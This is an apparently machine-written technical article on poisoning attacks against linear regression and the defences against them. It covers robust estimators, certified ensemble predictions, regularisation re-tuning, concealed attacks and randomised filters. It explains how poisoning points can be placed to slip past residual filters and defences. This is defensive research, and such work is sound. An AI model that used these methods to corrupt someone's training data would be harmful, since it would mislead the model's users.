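With 1,000 clean points and 50 poisoning points, there are about 10⁸⁶ ways to choose which 50 to leave out. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) formulates the search over these choices as a quadratic optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general.

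Faster methods rely on favourable data. According to *RobustLDS* (2026), a 2015 study proved that a gradient method for least trimmed squares recovers the true weights if the corruption is bounded and the features meet two conditions. Roughly, every large subset of the points must determine all the weights well, and no small subset may have too much leverage. The rent example fails the first condition.

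### What the clean data must look like

Klivans and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first polynomial-time algorithm to withstand an attacker who can change both features and responses. The attacker may replace a share q of the sample after seeing all of it. This setting also covers an attacker who adds points at a poisoning rate of q.

The proof assumes that no small group of honest points dominates the spread of the features. For every weighted sum z of the features, the clean data must satisfy

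average of z⁴ ≤ C² (average of z²)².

For normally distributed features, C² is 3. For a column that is 1 in 1% of the records and 0 in the rest, both averages are 0.01, so C² must be at least 100. The inequality must also have a proof of a particular algebraic form, which the algorithm uses. Normal and many other standard distributions meet this requirement.

Let E₂ and E₄ be the averages of the squared and fourth-power residuals of the best linear model on honest data. The algorithm's MSE on honest data is then at most

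(1 + O(√q)) E₂ + O(√q) √E₄,

plus an error that shrinks as the sample grows. O(√q) stands for √q times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The informal version of the theorem omits the root over E₄, but the proof includes it. The bound does not grow with the number of features, and if honest data fit a linear model exactly, the attacker can do almost nothing.

The bound only holds when q is below a constant divided by C². For a neighbourhood with 1% of the flats, the attacker's share must therefore be well below 1%. The constant is very small, because the detailed proof requires 100C√q to be less than 0.9. Even for normally distributed features, the bound covers fewer than three poisoning points in every 100,000. The algorithm may withstand far larger attacks, but this proof does not show that it does.

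Without some assumption about the features, no algorithm can guarantee a small error, however small the attack. Klivans and colleagues prove this with a regression on two features. In most honest records, both features equal the response, which lies between −1 and 1. If the first feature is ten times the response in the other 1%, only a model that relies entirely on the second feature predicts every honest record correctly. The attacker adds an equal number of points in which the second feature is ten times the response, so the learner cannot tell which unusual group is honest.

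Whatever weights the learner picks, its MSE will be at least 0.052 under one of the two possibilities, compared with 0.333 for always predicting zero. If only 0.01% of the honest records are unusual and the multiple is 100, this lower bound rises to 0.065, even though the attacker needs only a hundredth as many points.

### Removing points that pull together

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, combine a proof with a method that runs on ordinary regression software. It works as follows:

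1. Fit the regression to the remaining points.
2. For each point, calculate x(w·x − y), its contribution to the gradient of the loss, and subtract the average contribution.
3. Find the direction in which these contributions vary most. Score each point by the square of its component in that direction.
4. Stop if the scores add up to less than a threshold. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every point that scores above it, and start again.

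Poisoning points can move the weights far only if they pull strongly and in much the same direction. The contributions then vary unusually widely in that direction, even if no single point has a large residual.

The ten-point example with five copies of (1, 1) shows why the cutoff is random. After the first fit, the honest point at x = 1 has the highest score, so a learner who removed only the top point would remove an honest one. With the random cutoff, the learner has a 59% chance of removing all five copies at once, along with at least two honest points. Otherwise it removes only honest points. On average it removes 3.0 of the five copies and 2.5 of the ten honest points. The proof depends on the learner removing more poisoned points than honest ones on average over many rounds.

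The main assumption is that the honest points' contributions have variance at most V in every direction, for all weights the learner might consider. If the loss has curvature at least ξ in every direction, the excess loss is at most a constant times qV/ξ. The number of features again does not appear in this bound. By comparison, Diakonikolas and colleagues say that naive outlier removal tolerates a poisoning rate of only about 1/√d with d features.

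Rare categories also weaken this guarantee. If 1% of flats are in a neighbourhood, ξ is at most 0.01, so dividing by ξ multiplies the bound by at least 100. If honest contributions vary widely in one direction, V is large and poisoning points can pull in that direction without standing out. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few such directions.

For linear regression, their theorem guarantees that the learned weights are within O(√q) of the true ones, but it requires on the order of d⁵/q² samples. With 275 features, d⁵ alone is more than a trillion.

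In practice the method worked on much smaller data. One test used a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training points and 410 features, plus outliers equal to 10% of the clean data that were designed to make ridge regression set every weight to zero. *Sever* had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without an attack. The proof does not cover the tested version, because it removed a fixed share of points in each of four rounds. The learner also had to know the size of the attack to set that share.

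### Features with few underlying dimensions

Many datasets have columns that largely repeat one another. *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) assumes that k underlying quantities determine all the clean features, apart from some noise. The learner first looks for the n rows that k quantities explain best. It then describes every point by those quantities and fits the regression with the lowest trimmed loss.

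The attacker can interfere with the first step by making the wrong quantities look right. Let M be the largest number of clean points whose features need only k − 1 quantities. Without noise in the features, Liu and colleagues prove that the learner can always find the right quantities if

p + M < n,

and that otherwise some attack makes every algorithm fail at least half the time. Suppose the rent data have a column for a third neighbourhood, which has no honest flats. Then k is 2, n is 10 and M is 8, the number of flats in the first neighbourhood. If the attacker adds two false flats in the third neighbourhood, the learner cannot tell whether the second or the third is real. With noisy features, the learner succeeds only if the noise is smaller than the error from fitting the best wrong set of quantities to n − p clean rows.

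For the whole procedure, they bound the average squared difference between the learned and true predictions by

4σ² (1 + 1/√(1 − α))² log h,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the responses. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − c/h² for some constant c, so a larger h gives more confidence and a looser bound. (The paper prints log c, apparently by mistake.) At an α of 25%, this is 18.6σ² log h. If the noise has a typical size of 0.1, the bound is 0.19 log h, hardly better than the 0.25 that marks a ruined model. With noise of 0.02, it is 0.0074 log h.

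For the bound to hold, the regression step also needs a condition like p + M < n, which the lemma omits. The rent example violates the bound, because the honest rents have almost no noise but the model with the lowest trimmed loss is badly wrong for a fifth of the flats.

The exact procedure takes exponential time, so the practical version works like TRIM and can also stop at a local optimum. In tests on 400 synthetic rows with ten underlying quantities, the practical version identified every poisoned row when up to 190 were poisoned. On 18,000 records of web domains, it classified malicious sites almost perfectly until the attacker had more than 10,000 poisoning points. The paper reports this as 55% poisoning, but the rate was 36% if the attacker added the points to 18,000 clean records.

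### How much data the proofs require

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) compares results for normally distributed features. In the table below, error means the typical difference between the learned and true predictions, and σ is the typical size of the noise. The condition number κ is the features' largest variance in any direction divided by their smallest. The formulas leave out constants and most logarithms.

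| Computing time | Points needed | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d/q² | σq | q small |
| Polynomial | d²/q² | σq log(1/q) | q small |
| Nearly proportional to the data | d/q⁴ | σ√(qκ) | qκ below a constant |

The third row is their own result. It needs fewer points than the second only when the number of features d is greater than 1/q², which is 625 at a poisoning rate q of 4%. With 275 features, the second row gives 47 million points and the third gives 107 million. These figures are rough because the constants are unspecified, but both are far more than the 470 or so clean training points in the 2018 house-price experiments.

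Adil and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can fully avoid the limit on κ. When qκ is large, efficient algorithms may need at least the smaller of dq²κ² and d²q² points to do much better than always predicting zero. Their proof covers algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, which are a broad class.

These bounds treat a record as corrupted if any of its values is false. An attacker who has compromised sensors might falsify one feature in some records and a different feature in others. With 100 features and 1% of the values false in each, every record could contain a false value. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* proves that, for d normally distributed features, such an attacker can make estimation hopeless once the share of false values per feature reaches a constant multiple of 1/√d, instead of one half. Knowing which values are false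 would improve the learner's best achievable error by at most a constant factor.

### Certificates for single predictions

Hammoudeh and Lowd's approach needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. The learner uses a fixed rule, such as a hash of each record's contents, to divide the training data into separate blocks. It trains one model on each block and predicts the median of the models' outputs. Because the rule assigns each record independently of the others, an inserted point changes only one block.

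Suppose 11 models predict the rent of a flat, and 9 of them predict at most 1,200. The median is the sixth-lowest prediction, so it stays at or below 1,200 as long as six models do. Each inserted point can affect at most one model. Three insertions therefore leave at least six models at or below 1,200, and the median cannot exceed it. Four insertions might leave only five, which would let the median go over. For an odd number T of models, of which m are on the right side of the threshold, the certified budget is

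m − (T + 1)/2.

The same budget covers deletions and any mixture of the two, even if the attacker knows the rule and all the data. To certify a range, the learner calculates the budget for each end and takes the smaller one.

The certificate is also useful when the data may already contain poisoning points. If 9 of the 11 models trained on that data predict at or below 1,200, and at most three of the points are poisoned, then training on the honest points alone would also give a median at or below 1,200.

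This calculation assumes that a single change can make a model predict anything. If each of the nine models needed two changes to cross the threshold, the attacker would need eight changes to move four of them, so the budget would be seven instead of three. Hammoudeh and Lowd check whether one deletion is enough by retraining each model with every point left out in turn. A budget obtained this way covers poisoning points already in the data, but not future insertions.

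For least squares with limited values, the one-point formula can give a guarantee against a single inserted point. The point moves the prediction for a case with leverage h₀ by at most √h₀ |r|/2, where |r| is the largest residual that any permitted point could have. If the prediction plus this amount is still below the threshold, one inserted point cannot raise it above the threshold.

### What certificates cost

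To certify p insertions, the learner needs at least 2p + 1 models, even if they all agree. At a poisoning rate q, the average block then has about 1/(2q) points, however large the dataset. This is 50 points at a rate of 1% and about 12 at 4%. A least-squares model with d weights needs at least d points, so a learner using separate blocks can certify a poisoning rate of at most about 1/(2d). For 275 features, the limit is 0.18%. The two-change calculation relaxes this limit somewhat.

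Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression datasets and one spam dataset, using ridge regression or boosted decision trees for the individual models. They certified a house price prediction if it was guaranteed to stay within 15% of the true price. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, they certified 50% of test predictions against changes to 1% of the training set, or about 26 records. They got the same result for life expectancy, where predictions had to stay within three years of the true value. Both figures come from a version of the method with overlapping blocks and the two-change calculation, so they apply to deletions.

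Another version predicts the median response of the most similar training records, without fitting a regression. An inserted record can displace only one of these neighbours, so the same counting argument applies to insertions. This version certified 30% of the Ames predictions against changes to 4% of the training set, or about 104 records. But the model ensembles' best certified accuracy was up to 3.5 times as high.

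Smaller blocks make the individual models worse. Going from one model trained on all the data to the largest number of blocks reduced the ensembles' peak accuracy by up to 28%. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore recommend the smallest number of blocks that covers the largest expected attack.

### Choosing between the two

A bound on the whole model suits a learner who cares about average error or who interprets the weights, but it gives little protection to any one case. An attack that can add at most 0.001 to the MSE over 1,000 cases can still make one prediction wrong by the full range of the response. The learner also cannot verify the assumptions using data that may be poisoned, and it cannot calculate a limit for its own model because the constants are unspecified. These proofs are more useful for choosing between methods and identifying weak points, such as rare categories.

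A certificate suits decisions made one at a time, especially if a person can review predictions that are certified only against small poisoning budgets. For example, a clinic could accept a predicted Warfarin dose automatically only if its certificate covers as many poisoned records as several contributors could supply. However, many predictions may have no useful certificate, particularly in a model with many features.

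For the rent model with 1,000 listings and up to 50 false ones, the learner would need 101 models with about ten listings each, too few for most regressions. If the learner verified landlords' identities and so limited the attacker to five listings, it would need only 11 models with about 91 listings each.

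## Testing a defence against an attacker who expects it

Most of the tests described so far used poisoning points designed to harm a learner with no defence, so they measure how well a defence handles an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who knows about the defence would choose different points, and the learner needs to estimate the damage from those before relying on the defence.

Suppose the learner in the ten-point example has confirmed the line y = 0.3x on trusted records and rejects any new point whose response is more than 0.2 away from it. The best attack on an undefended learner is (1, 1), which has a residual of 0.7. The filter rejects this point, so the attack does no damage. An attacker who knows the limit sends (1, 0.5) instead, which passes the filter and raises the clean MSE to 0.00065. The filter still helps, because the attacker could have raised the MSE to 0.0080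 without it, but testing it only against (1, 1) would miss the remaining damage.

In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ou and Samavi (2019) criticise earlier work on classifiers for having the attacker plan as if there were no defender. To correct this in the bilevel problem, the lower level should contain the learner's whole procedure, including any filter, any guess at the number of poisoning points and the choice of λ.

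### Re-tuning the penalty after an attack

Even a learner with no special defence may respond to an attack by choosing a different λ. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that attacks computed at a fixed λ make regularised models look more vulnerable than they are. They assume that the learner has a small trusted validation set, V, and picks the λ that gives the lowest error on it. The attacker and the learner then both act at the upper level:

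minimise over λ: loss on V, and maximise over P: the attacker's objective,

subject to the weights minimising the training loss on the clean and poisoned data for that λ. This is a multiobjective bilevel problem, because the upper level has two goals. If the attacker also wants to raise the loss on V, the two goals become one minimax problem:

min over λ, max over P: loss on V.

To solve it, they repeatedly move the poisoning points in the direction that raises this loss and λ in the direction that lowers it.

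The order of moves matters here too, because the learner has an advantage if it chooses the penalty λ after the attack, as the ten-point example showed. Read literally, the formula describes a learner who commits to λ before the attack, while the papers describe one who adjusts λ to it. A method that updates both players together doesn't clearly correspond to either order.

The 2020 experiments trained logistic regression on three two-class image problems, with 512 training images and up to 85 poisoning points. As the attack grew, the chosen λ rose and the weights shrank. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, repeated the test with 5,000 training images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%. They compared several ways of setting λ:

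- With no penalty, or with a λ chosen on clean data before the attack, the test error rose sharply.
- With a large fixed λ, it rose much less, but the model was less accurate when there was no attack.
- With λ re-tuned on trusted data, the model did about as well as an unpenalised one on clean data and about as well as the heavily penalised one under a large attack.

The re-tuned λ increased at first and then levelled off, so it compensated for the attack only up to a point. The results were similar for ridge and LASSO penalties and for neural networks.

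The trusted set contained 500 or 1,000 images. On two of the three datasets, the re-tuned model had a lower error under attack with the smaller set, because the attacker in these tests knew the trusted set's contents and could use them to design more damaging points.

### Why a fixed λ misjudges the damage

The ten-point example shows that an assessor who ignores re-tuning can err in either direction. Five copies of (1, 1) raise a least-squares learner's clean MSE to 0.060. A ridge learner that tunes λ on trusted points chooses 0.78, which restores the slope to exactly 0.3. The right λ would be 0.21 for one copy and 1.17 for ten, so it rises with the size of the attack here too.

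The attacker's best response is to pull the slope down instead. Five copies of (1, 0) give a slope of 0.131 and a clean MSE of 0.0111. The learner's best choice is then λ = 0, because any penalty would lower the slope further. An assessor who kept λ at zero would report a clean MSE of 0.060, more than five times this learner's true worst case. An assessor who designed the attack at λ = 0 and then let the learner re-tune would report no damage.

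Re-tuning depends on having trusted data. Suppose the validation data contain the same mixture as the training data, ten honest points and five copies of (1, 1). The slope that best fits this mixture is 0.695, the poisoned least-squares slope, so the learner chooses λ = 0 and gains nothing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation on the received data has the same weakness, because every split can contain poisoning points. This is consistent with the tests of *Flip*, in which most regressions lost accuracy even though the learner re-tuned them on the poisoned data.

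Both studies of re-tuning used classifiers, so applying their results to linear regression is an inference. Re-tuning may help less in regression, because a large λ may reduce a regression's accuracy more than a classifier's. A two-class linear model predicts a class from the sign of w·x + b, so halving w and b changes none of its decisions, whereas the same change in a regression halves every prediction.

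There is little direct evidence on regression. In their 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose λ for ridge regression by cross-validation on clean data, and the values were so low that they set λ to zero in the main experiments. The study therefore doesn't show which λ a learner would choose after an attack. The researchers also stopped training after 30 to 70 gradient steps, which itself regularizes the fit. For the loan data they used 30 steps of size 0.1, which cover about 96% of the distance to the least-squares solution in a direction where the features have variance 1, but only 26% where the variance is 0.1.

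### Attacks that give up damage to avoid detection

The 2026 study is mainly about an attacker who wants to raise the error without being noticed. The attacker maximises a weighted combination of damage to the model and closeness to where honest points would lie. A damage weight of 1 gives the usual attack, while at 0.1 the attacker aims mostly for concealment.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested these attacks at poisoning rates of up to 45% on four datasets:

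| Dataset | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

Without a defence, the test error rose with the damage weight, so concealment made the attack less effective. Against TRIM, *Sever* and Huber loss, concealment often helped the attacker. When the damage weight was 0.1, most defences gave a higher error than no defence. Huber loss did poorly on every dataset except the appliance data. Against the most aggressive attack, some defences helped at low poisoning rates, such as those below 15%, but did harm at higher ones.

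A filter can do harm by discarding honest points, as TRIM did in the example with five copies. In a synthetic test, TRIM began to fail at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the number of poisoning points.

The defences had less favourable settings on the real datasets. Those that need to know how many points to reject always rejected 40%, whatever the true poisoning rate. When that rate is 10%, such a defence must discard at least a third of the honest points. A learner who fears a very large attack could realistically make this mistake, but the results don't show how the defences would perform with a better estimate. *Proda*, which the study included in a second comparison, fitted its models to groups of five points, far too few to determine the weights of a regression with 88 features.

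Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the defence, so that they could use one attack against several defences. They acknowledge that an attack designed for a particular defence could do more damage, so their results don't give the worst case for any of them.

### BayesClean

*BayesClean*, a defence proposed in the same study, needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. The learner fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The variance σ² combines the estimated noise in the data with the uncertainty about the weights. The learner then removes points whose responses lie too many standard deviations from their predicted means.

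Poisoning points that do not follow the trend in the clean data raise the estimated noise, which widens the band of accepted responses. The wider band can keep clean points in the training set after the attack has moved the fit, but it also admits more poisoning points.

In the experiments, *BayesClean* was competitive with the other defences against small, aggressive attacks and better than most of them when the poisoning rate exceeded 20% or 30%, including against concealed attacks. DUTI, which looks for the training points most responsible for errors on trusted records, also did well on most datasets, but it did badly on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted records.

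The published rule for *BayesClean* appears to contain a mistake. It accepts a point if |y| ≤ |μ + cσ|, so when μ = −cσ it would accept only a response of exactly zero. The paper's description suggests the intended condition is |y − μ| ≤ cσ. The experiments used c = 0.5, which under the intended condition would keep only about 38% of unpoisoned points if their residuals were normally distributed. The learner doesn't have to specify how many points to remove, but the choice of c largely determines that number.

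The study did not test *BayesClean* against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might try to widen the accepted band, so a learner considering this defence should test that case.

### How a filter limits damage without stopping the attack

A defence can be worth using even if it increases the error from a concealed attack. Suppose an aggressive attack gives an undefended model an MSE of 0.100 and a concealed one gives it 0.020. A filter changes these to 0.015 and 0.025, respectively. It raises the error under the concealed attack by 25%, but cuts the highest error the attacker can cause from 0.100 to 0.025. The 2026 study reports each defence's effect separately for each type of attack, which helps explain the defences but doesn't show whether one is worth using against an attacker who can choose between attacks.

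When a filter measures residuals from a trusted line, the one-point formula gives the limit on damage. If the filter permits residuals up to 0.2, the attacker in the ten-point example needs about ten copies of (1, 0.5) to do as much damage as a single (1, 1). However many copies the attacker adds, the slope can't rise above 0.5, and the clean MSE stays below 0.0154.

This guarantee no longer holds if the learner measures residuals from its latest fit. Suppose the learner refits after every new record and accepts the next one if it lies within 0.2 of the new line. An attacker who always submits a point at x = 1 that just passes can raise the slope to 0.538 with ten points. The clean MSE is then 0.022, compared with 0.0080 for ten points under a filter with a fixed reference line. The learner needs to update a trusted reference line when the world changes, but it should use verified records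 to do so.

### Randomising the defence

An attacker who knows the filter's limit can put every point just inside it, so a learner may want to keep the limit uncertain. Suppose the learner can choose between limits of 0.2 and 0.4, and the stricter one adds 0.001 to the clean MSE because it removes some useful honest records. The attacker chooses between a point that passes both filters and one that passes only the looser filter:

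| Learner's limit | Attacker sends (1, 0.5) | Attacker sends (1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00165 | 0.00100 |
| 0.4 | 0.00065 | 0.00262 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the learner uses the looser limit, the attacker sends (1, 0.7), and the learner then does better with the stricter limit. If the learner switches, the attacker sends (1, 0.5), which makes the looser limit better again. The learner's best strategy is to choose at random, using the looser limit with probability 1/4 and the stricter limit otherwise. The expected clean MSE is then 0.0014 under either attack, compared with 0.00165 for the better fixed limit.

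Ou and Samavi analyse a game of this kind for filters that remove points far from the centre of the data. In the abstract, they claim to prove that no equilibrium in fixed choices exists, but their proposition states only that one is "very unlikely", because the proof leaves an exceptional case. They also argue that an equilibrium with randomised choices exists. Points closer to the centre do less damage but survive the filter more often, and in this equilibrium the learner sets the probability of each filter limit so that the attacker does equally well against any of the limits in use.

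An experiment tested this defence on 4,601 emails, using a linear spam classifier and an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Choosing at random between removing 5.8% and 15.7% of the points gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Adding a third option raised this to 86.1%, and further options made little difference. Both results were better than those of any fixed filter tested. However, the paper reports no variation between runs, and the gain from the third option amounts to about seven emails in the test set. The paper also estimates the inputs to the game from the results for fixed filters, apparently on the same test data. The experiment supports randomisation for one classifier, but the benefit of randomisation for linear regression remains untested.

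Other poisoning games do have stable solutions in fixed choices. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) considers vehicles that train a shared model, and gives both players a cost for acting. The attacker decides whether to attack and the defender whether to defend. The stable outcomes depend on these costs:

- Both act if the attack is worth its cost even against the defence, and the defence saves at least as much as it costs.
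- Only the attacker acts if the attack is worth its cost against an undefended model, but the defence costs more than it saves.
- Neither acts if the attack costs more than it gains even without a defence.

In the remaining cases, the players randomise. For example, suppose that an attack does damage worth 10 without a defence and 2 with one, and that attacking costs 5 and defending costs 2. The attacker then attacks 25% of the time and the defender defends 62.5% of the time.

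The two results concern different decisions. If false rental listings cost almost nothing to submit, the attacker will always attack and the learner should always defend, so those choices are stable. The learner still has to decide how strict the filter should be, and it may do best by choosing the strictness at random.

Randomisation requires the learner to keep each draw secret, which is difficult if the attacker can see which records the learner retains. The guarantee also applies only to the average. A learner who draws the looser limit when the attacker has sent (1, 0.7) has a clean MSE of 0.00262 and keeps that model until the next refit.

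### A test procedure

The following procedure tests a complete training method, using the rent model with 1,000 listings as an example.

1. Divide the verified records into two sets. Of the 300 verified tenancies, the learner might use 100 to tune λ and the filter, and keep 200 for measuring the error. If the deployed learner won't have trusted data for tuning, the test should make it tune on the poisoned data.
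2. Measure the cost on clean data by training with and without the defence when there is no attack.
3. Vary the budget, for instance from 10 to 100 false listings, while the learner continues to assume 50. This reveals what happens when its estimate is wrong.
4. At each budget, try an attack designed for an undefended learner, a concealed attack, and an attack by someone who knows the whole procedure. For the last of these, the assessor can change the poisoning points a little at a time, rerun the complete defence, and keep each change that raises the clean error. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house-price data in the 2018 study, so 10,000 reruns at that speed would take less than four minutes.
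5. Let the learner re-tune everything it would normally tune after each attack, including λ. If the defence is random, average the error over its draws for each attack.
6. Report the highest error at each budget next to the cost on clean data. An average over attacks would hide the one that an informed attacker would choose.

These figures also indicate when a defence is worth its cost. If it adds C to the error without an attack and lowers the worst error under attack by B, it reduces the expected error when the probability of an attack exceeds

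C/(B + C).

For a defence that adds 0.001 to the clean MSE and lowers the worst case by 0.009, the threshold is 10%. B is an estimate, because a stronger search might find a worse attack on either the defended or the undefended model.
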